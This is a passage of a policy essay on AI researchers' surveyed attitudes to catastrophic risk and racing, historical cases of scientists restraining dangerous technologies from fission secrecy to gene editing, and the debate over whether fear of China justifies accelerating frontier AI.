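Each method biases the answers differently. A direct question about extinction prompts people to consider a risk they might never have raised, and people are bad at estimating the probability of events that have never happened. An open question about a single worry misses the respondent's other worries. Taken together, the results probably mean that a large share of AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few treat it as their main concern. The estimated probability matters more than the ranking when choosing between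 care and speed. A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has a strong reason to be careful, even if she worries more often about fake news.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite two other surveys that fit this mixed picture. In Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

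### Trust and military work in 2019

A survey from September and October 2019 is still the best source on whom researchers trust and what work they would refuse. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Of the 3,030 people contacted, all with papers at NeurIPS or another leading conference, 524 answered at least part of the survey. The scores for particular companies are out of date, because the survey took place three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had only just stopped being a pure non-profit.

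The survey asked respondents how much they would trust each organisation to act "in the best interests of the public" if it could strongly shape advanced AI. Scores ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. In a 2018 survey with a similar question, the American public gave the United Nations only 1.06.

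The public and researchers disagreed most about the military. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56, one of the highest scores it gave any institution. A national AI programme led by the armed forces would therefore have started with the public's confidence, but many of the researchers it needed to hire would not have trusted it.

Researchers also trusted the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba less than any of the American companies on the list except Facebook. Background partly explains this. Researchers who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who had studied in the United States did. Since the sample included few people working in China, the low overall scores mostly reflect how researchers elsewhere saw Chinese companies and are weak evidence of how the companies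 behaved.

Despite that distrust, researchers did not treat competition between the two countries as a high priority. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" 13 issues over the next ten years. Most issues scored about 2.5 out of 3, but reducing the risks from competition between the United States and China scored 1.77, the lowest of all. The American public gave it 2.52. The wording may explain some of the gap, because a researcher could think the risk serious and still doubt that companies and governments would manage it well. But in the 2024 survey, which asked a completely different question, very few researchers raised the subject unprompted.

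The researchers opposed some military uses of AI much more than others. The survey asked each person whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on two of three applications. Of those asked about each, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, which respondents slightly supported on average. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate survey of AI professionals in the United States, by Aiken, Kagan and Page, which also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to others. These objections are to particular uses, so a defence ministry could probably recruit many of the same people to work on supply chains.

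Zhang and colleagues also asked what opponents would do if their own organisation took on the work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public or to the media. In 2018, Google decided to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing images, after thousands of its employees objected. Of the respondents, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

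Researchers' views on publishing also combined principle with exceptions. Merton's norm of shared findings had strong support when applied to ideas, with 84% saying that researchers must always share a general description of their methods. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, which others could use immediately. Some 59% also wanted research institutions to discuss a paper's ethical consequences before publishing it. By 2019, many researchers had already accepted limits on openness that were not on Merton's list.

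### Company staff and researchers in China

There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of frontier company staff, nor any large recent survey of what AI researchers in China think about racing or restraint, although these groups are the closest to the race. About 300 of the researchers in the 2024 survey worked in China, but the questionnaire was available only in English and the paper does not report their answers separately.

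More recent expert studies have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, of whom nine worked at frontier companies and 17 came from Asia. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and how to address them. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but also some unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts.

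*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes 25 interviews from August and September 2025, the nearest thing to a survey of company staff. The interviewees came from frontier companies and universities, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, largely because they thought faster progress would make other dangers worse. Company researchers regularly discussed AI improving itself with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to do so, while the academics were sceptical that it would happen.

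Twenty-five people are too few to represent thousands, but the contrast is interesting because the larger surveys found few differences in principle between academia and industry. Researchers in both sectors had similar views on sharing research in 2019. In 2024, 47% of academics and 43% of industrial researchers thought companies should train models only on work whose creators had given permission. Perhaps the two groups differ less in their values than in what they expect AI to be able to do soon. If so, a sample of academics could reflect company researchers' principles fairly well but not how urgent they think the danger is.

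Researchers who agreed about the danger did not agree about remedies. The interviewees doubted that "red lines", fixed limits that developers must not cross, would work and preferred measures to make companies more transparent.

Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result is more direct than anything in the earlier surveys, but its meaning depends on whether respondents imagined everyone slowing down together or their own country doing so alone. In a stag hunt, a person could sensibly favour a joint slowdown and reject a unilateral one.

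### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked the American public about the conflict between safety and national leadership more directly than they have asked researchers. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it rose from 26% among people under 30 to 56% among those 65 and over.

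People can want their country to lead in AI without accepting weaker safeguards to achieve it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters had also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. The April question presented the loss only as a possibility, and support might fall if the loss looked certain or the rules had visible drawbacks.

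Other polls found similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly fewer than half wanted the same for competing with China. In a survey described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of American national security practitioners put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue AI leadership.

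These polls weaken the claim that politicians must race because voters demand it. They are less useful for comparing voters with researchers, since no large survey has asked researchers to make the same choice.

### What stated values cannot show

The 2024 survey's official response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began it, but fewer than 4% of the people invited answered the question about their greatest worry. Of those who answered, 3% named existential risk. Nobody knows how the others would have answered, but if 10% of them would have named it, the true figure would be close to 10%. Zhang and colleagues had a better response rate, 17%, and could compare respondents with nonrespondents. Respondents were more likely to work in universities and had less influential publication records, so even this survey underrepresented the researchers with the most influence over the race.

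Departures can change a company's apparent values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it is moving too fast, and 20 of those 30 resign. A survey the next day would find 10 critics among the remaining 80 researchers, a drop from 30% to 12.5%. The company would look more united, although opposition to its policy would be as widespread in the field as before. Recruitment can have the opposite effect if a company known for its concern about safety attracts people who share that concern.

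Speaking up also carries risks that anonymous questionnaires remove. As of late July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had withheld their names, even though its request was mild. Resigning is much harder than signing. The 31% who told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign or threaten to resign were answering a hypothetical question, and threatening to resign is easier than resigning, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how many would actually leave.

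Staying at an AI company does not prove that a researcher's stated fear is insincere. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda studies what happens inside AI models, and a person with that estimate might stay because such work could make the models safer. Another might stay for the salary, or in the belief that a replacement would care less. A survey that records only the 10% estimate would not show these different reasons. Researchers who agree with each other may still have no control over the decision, like the atomic scientists polled in Chicago in July 1945 about how to use the bomb.

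Most of these questions also measure values rather than norms, since they rarely cover what a researcher expects her colleagues to do. A forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes asking researchers at frontier companies whether they would accept personal risk and pledge to pause their work under certain conditions. If the condition were that enough others joined, the answers would show how many colleagues each researcher would need to join her.

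## What happened when earlier scientists tried to hold back a dangerous technology?

Physicists and biologists have tried several times to hold back work they thought dangerous, and their actions are better evidence than what AI researchers say they would do. Four circumstances help explain how these attempts turned out: how many people had to agree, whether they could detect violations, what they gave up by holding back, and whether a government wanted the technology.

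### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those could strike two more atoms, and so on. In 1935 he suggested that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. They also thought, correctly, that the mechanisms he was then considering would not work.

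In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that a neutron could split a uranium atom. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by preparing for it.

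In March, Fermi's and Szilard's groups and a French team under Frédéric Joliot all found that fission releases neutrons. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on the day the Columbia physicists finished writing up their results. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, who favored delay, and the *Physical Review* held the papers back. Szilard and his friends then telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted that the plan would work.

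Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team could hardly imagine that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. The French might also lose funding for nuclear power if others published first, and a press release had led them to think, wrongly, that the key result was already public in America.

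His team's next paper, in April 1939, put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The plan had needed the consent of every laboratory able to do the experiment, and one refusal ended it. Everybody could see the refusal because the results were published, but by then they could not be taken back.

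Szilard kept trying. He withheld his own paper on reactors and proposed paying young physicists for giving up publications that could have made their names. The US government left the matter to the scientists. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he kept it secret after a senior Columbia colleague also asked. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium. Protests about the publication helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee had stopped the publication of sensitive American results.

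German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The effect may have been smaller, since the Germans decided in 1942 that a bomb would take more effort than they could afford, as Wellerstein (2015) describes in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*

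By the time the American physicists agreed to secrecy, France was falling to the German army. One of them, Ernest Lawrence, told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Their secrecy also did nothing to stop anyone in America from building a bomb, and Szilard and Albert Einstein had themselves urged the US government to support fission research. The physicists held back information when doing so helped one side in a war, which is much easier than holding back the technology.

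### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German effort and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, answered that he could not disregard a German bomb until somebody had explained away every sign of one.

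In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Years later he called the documents from Strasbourg "irrefutable" (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*), but at the time he was less sure and wanted confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945. A Manhattan Project scientist in late 1944 could have had good reason to think the race was over, but not proof.

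Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Allied atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. By his own account, he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Once Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, no one else at Los Alamos left.

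In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explained why those who shared his concerns had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right, and these scientists put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

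When Rotblat asked to leave the project, security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded that their file on him was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and they agreed on a cover story about his wife in Poland. A resignation can influence colleagues only if they know the reason for it. The project lost one physicist, with no visible effect on its course. Rotblat gave this account forty years later, and Wellerstein notes that a biographer has suggested other reasons for his leaving.

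### The Franck Report and the Chicago poll

The scientists at the Chicago laboratory had finished much of their work by 1945 and had time to think about the consequences. In June a committee of seven, chaired by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a secret memorandum opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mainly on grounds of American security (*The Franck Report*; Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy could not protect the country for more than a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. A larger stockpile would not make it safe either, since a rival afraid of being outgunned might strike first. They believed that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement required.

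The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still did not surrender, America might then use the bomb against it with the United Nations' approval. But if no international agreement to control nuclear weapons could be reached, the report recommended that America delay revealing the bomb, to increase its lead before the arms race began. The case for a demonstration therefore depended on the hope of an agreement.

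Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The scientists had judged Soviet abilities better than the officials, but their advice did not prevail. Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, were among the scientists with access to senior officials, and they recommended immediate military use, according to CERN Courier. Military censors inked out parts of Franck's memorandum. It became the founding text of nuclear arms control only after it was published in May 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016).

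In July 1945 the laboratory polled its scientists on how to use the bomb. Daniels (1945) gave the results in a memo to Compton, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
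| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could cite these figures, since about 83% wanted some kind of demonstration first, but 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full military use. The most popular choice was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over empty land to an attack on a base. The section chiefs showed the questions to only some of their staff, and about two-thirds of the academic personnel in the divisions polled took part.

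The decision belonged to the president, and by then the government had nearly everything it needed from the scientists. They would have had more bargaining power in 1942, but hardly any of them wanted to use that power then, because they feared Germany.

### The Baruch Plan

After the war, many of the scientists campaigned to put atomic energy under international control. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer drafted the most detailed plan, which the US government published in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

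Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, added swift punishment for violators to the plan and removed the great powers' right to veto it (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey before America gave up anything comparable. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

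Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American leaders expected their monopoly to last for years and valued the power it gave them. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, which Soviet leaders saw as a threat to their country's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they have less evidence about Soviet thinking than American thinking. Only two governments really had to agree, and they could not, so having few parties does not guarantee success when each wants the weapon. There were fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

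Scientists helped make a radical idea official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But they lost control of the idea, and in 1946 they spent much of their energy on a separate fight over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy in the United States.

### Pugwash

Rotblat spent much of his later life on the Pugwash Conferences, which since 1957 have brought together scientists from rival countries for unofficial dialogue, meaning talks between people who do not negotiate for their governments. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists worked out the idea of monitoring nuclear tests with sealed boxes of earthquake sensors. British Pugwash (2025) credits the meeting with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. However, the treaty banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, and the boxes would have detected underground tests.

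The evidence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. A country that fears its missiles will not get through such defences has a reason to build more missiles. A group of American and Soviet scientists who met after Pugwash conferences discussed this problem for years. According to von Hippel (2025), the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues, who then convinced the Soviet leadership. Suburban Americans who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes also helped turn Congress against the system.

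Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the main scholarly case that such networks at times played a crucial part in Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. A 1972 Soviet report, reproduced by ICTP, traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, but it came from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant with an obvious interest in saying so. In its *Award ceremony speech* for the 1995 Peace Prize, given to Rotblat and Pugwash, the Norwegian Nobel Committee said only that the movement "probably played a not insignificant part" in four agreements.

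Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain that historians find it hard to be more definite because the conferences worked informally and many relevant documents are still classified. Some critics have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy.

Rani's case study of Pugwash and the 1972 treaty found good evidence that the talks changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that those scientists then persuaded their government. Soviet leaders already had other reasons to accept limits. Rani chose the case because it was a likely success, so it indicates how much unofficial dialogue can achieve at its best but provides little evidence of how much it usually achieves. Even so, these agreements had two advantages over the Baruch Plan. Each government could check the other's compliance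 from outside, using satellites and instruments, and neither had to give up its nuclear weapons.

### Gene splicing and edited babies

Biologists paused a line of research in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already put off an experiment of the second kind.

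In February 1975 about 140 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. They replaced the pause with precautions based on the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were still to avoid the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

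No violation of the pause has come to light. Few laboratories had the necessary skill, most depended on public money, and the pause lasted only seven months. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so nobody lost a product. Violations would have been hard to detect, though. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used genetic material that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved, and the public learned of it only months later. The rules soon loosened as biologists found that the risks were smaller than they had feared.

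The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a huge secret programme to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering, although it had signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The scientists' restraint held in open research but did not stop the Soviet government from pursuing these weapons.

Later pauses have been more contested. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make a deadly bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. They then resumed, arguing that the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics replied that an accident could start one. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017.

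One scientist defied calls for restraint in editing human embryos. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public.

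More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment at once. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The norm did not prevent the violation, but colleagues and a government enforced it afterwards. The damage was also limited because the violation did not force other doctors to follow, whereas Joliot's publication in 1939 had helped to start government programmes in rival countries.

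### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The table compares the main attempts.

| Attempt | Who had to agree | Could others see a violation? | Cost of restraint | Did a state want the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Yes, but too late | Credit and funding | Not yet |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Yes, but too late | Credit | Yes, and secrecy helped it |
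| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mainly two governments | Only with intrusive inspections | A monopoly for one, secrecy for the other | Yes, both |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Two governments | Yes, from satellites | Modest | Less and less |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field | Often not | Months of delay | Not openly, but the Soviet Union did in secret |
| Edited babies, 2015 | Every capable clinic | Often only after a birth | Small for most scientists | No |

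Restraint on the technology itself lasted only where no powerful state badly wanted the result or where each side could verify what the other was doing. Frontier AI is closest to the Baruch Plan on both counts. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these partly because they were dramatic.

Several writers nevertheless think the nuclear cases hold lessons for AI. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, published a study by Katja Grace of whether Szilard had reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives advanced AI as a reason for studying the question. Zaidi and Dafoe make the fullest argument. They point out that both technologies rest on fast-moving science, that experts have seen both as threats to humanity's existence, and that rival countries have competed over both. They also argue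 that a proposal that looks naive today could become official policy after a shock, since in 1946 the United States had a monopoly on a decisive weapon and seriously considered giving it up.

People draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, argues that agreements on AI should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The second lesson fits the record better, since the nuclear agreements that governments signed were all partial.

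Zaidi and Dafoe also give the strongest reasons for doubt. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies are building AI and already earn money from it worldwide, so restraint costs far more. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but they cannot tell what model a data centre is training. Governments can also control uranium without disrupting much other industry. More bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so the nuclear race had a level at which both sides could safely stop. There is no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI, which makes the nuclear race an optimistic comparison in this respect.

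Some differences between AI and nuclear research have narrowed since 2021. Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as much more open, but frontier companies now guard their best methods. They also thought AI's dangers were harder to picture, but many of the people building it now warn of them in public. However, no AI accident has affected public opinion the way the bombing of Hiroshima did.

Berg doubted that others could easily repeat his success. In 2008, he argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should raise concerns early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By that standard, AI researchers missed the best moment years ago. Unlike Rotblat, though, most of them can leave without asking permission, and many can say why they left.

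## Is fear of a rival country a good reason to keep building?

Many Manhattan Project scientists kept working because they feared a German bomb, although Germany was never close to having one. AI developers now give a similar reason for continuing, with China as the feared rival, and they may have better grounds than the physicists did. Their argument usually has four premises:

1. China will build very powerful AI.
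2. The first country to build it will gain lasting power over the others.
3. China would use that power worse than the United States would.
4. American restraint would not make China slow down or take more care.

If all four are true, Americans who slow down only change who wins. The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, though its defenders often leave this unsaid. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares people who expect superintelligence to let one country dominate the world with people who expect it to cause human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about whether anyone can keep it under control.

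### The case for staying ahead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that can appeal even to people who fear AI more than they fear China. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared the military advantage from superintelligence to the advantage from nuclear weapons. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country well ahead could use part of its lead to take precautions. The worst situation, in his view, would be a close race in which neither side dared to stop for safety work.

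Dario Amodei used similar reasoning in September 2026 to argue for slowing down. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. However, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei expects that if those projects got ahead, they would neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Even if they avoided that danger, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

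A larger lead would therefore leave more room for caution. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He predicted that these measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

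In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, it will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He supported talks with China about safety, provided export controls stayed in place.

On December 6, Anthropic's CEO sounded more open to a pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reported that he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported that he would also want a way to verify the pause. A player in a stag hunt reasons this way if he prefers joint restraint but doubts that the other side will cooperate.

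Others reject even Amodei's limited slowdown. President Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (BNN Bloomberg, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A month later, he conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

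The journalist Elliot Leavy made a more specific case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), which argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. China already leads in these models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy pointed out that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so rules that require an owner to be able to withdraw a model would rule out open release. This is a good objection to those rules but a weaker one to slowing the most advanced research, because an American company could still publish models well behind its best ones.

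In *Racing toward clarity*, an essay in a 2025 RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rival powers more stable, contrary to the assumption that speed makes war more likely. One possible reason is that AGI could help leaders avoid the misjudgements that start wars, since it may be less prone than people to emotion and errors of reasoning.

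That benefit would come only once the systems worked well and leaders on both sides trusted them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry more about the period before then. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. They would also have less time to decide in a crisis. Getting through this period faster would help only if rushing did not make it more dangerous.

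### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies will almost certainly keep building more powerful AI. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. It is much less clear that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States does and use it to dominate the world.

Rendall and colleagues found that China's public statements and behaviour did not obviously suggest it had that goal. They also found less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because a state can hide what it is doing, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

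Computing power is a better guide to China's chances in the race than speeches or announced budgets, because export controls limit what Chinese money can buy. The Chinese company Huawei will have 4% of the computing capacity of the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. This comparison understates what China can use, since Chinese companies also get American chips through smugglers and rent computing power abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one. China would therefore struggle to win by scale alone in the near future, whatever its government wants.

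In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, studied where the story of a Chinese sprint in AI comes from. He concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He does not deny that the United States and China compete, and he thinks it plausible that AI could one day give its leading developer a lasting advantage, but he doubts that China is racing for that advantage now.

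Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes some of the ways the industry promoted the idea of a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an earlier essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI.

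Companies have several reasons to promote fear of a rival country. In the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that an AI company looks like "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its product will decide national security, which raises its value and its influence on policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, so limits on Chinese developers would protect its business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the American scholar Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

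Global Times belongs to the Chinese state and has its own interest in discrediting export controls. More importantly, a company can profit from a true claim. A company's profit motive is a reason to ask for evidence beyond its own statements about China, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

### How long would a lead last?

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best publicly available American models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger. In September, Global Times reported that Clément Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, had predicted that China could catch up as early as this year. China has stayed close but has not yet caught up.

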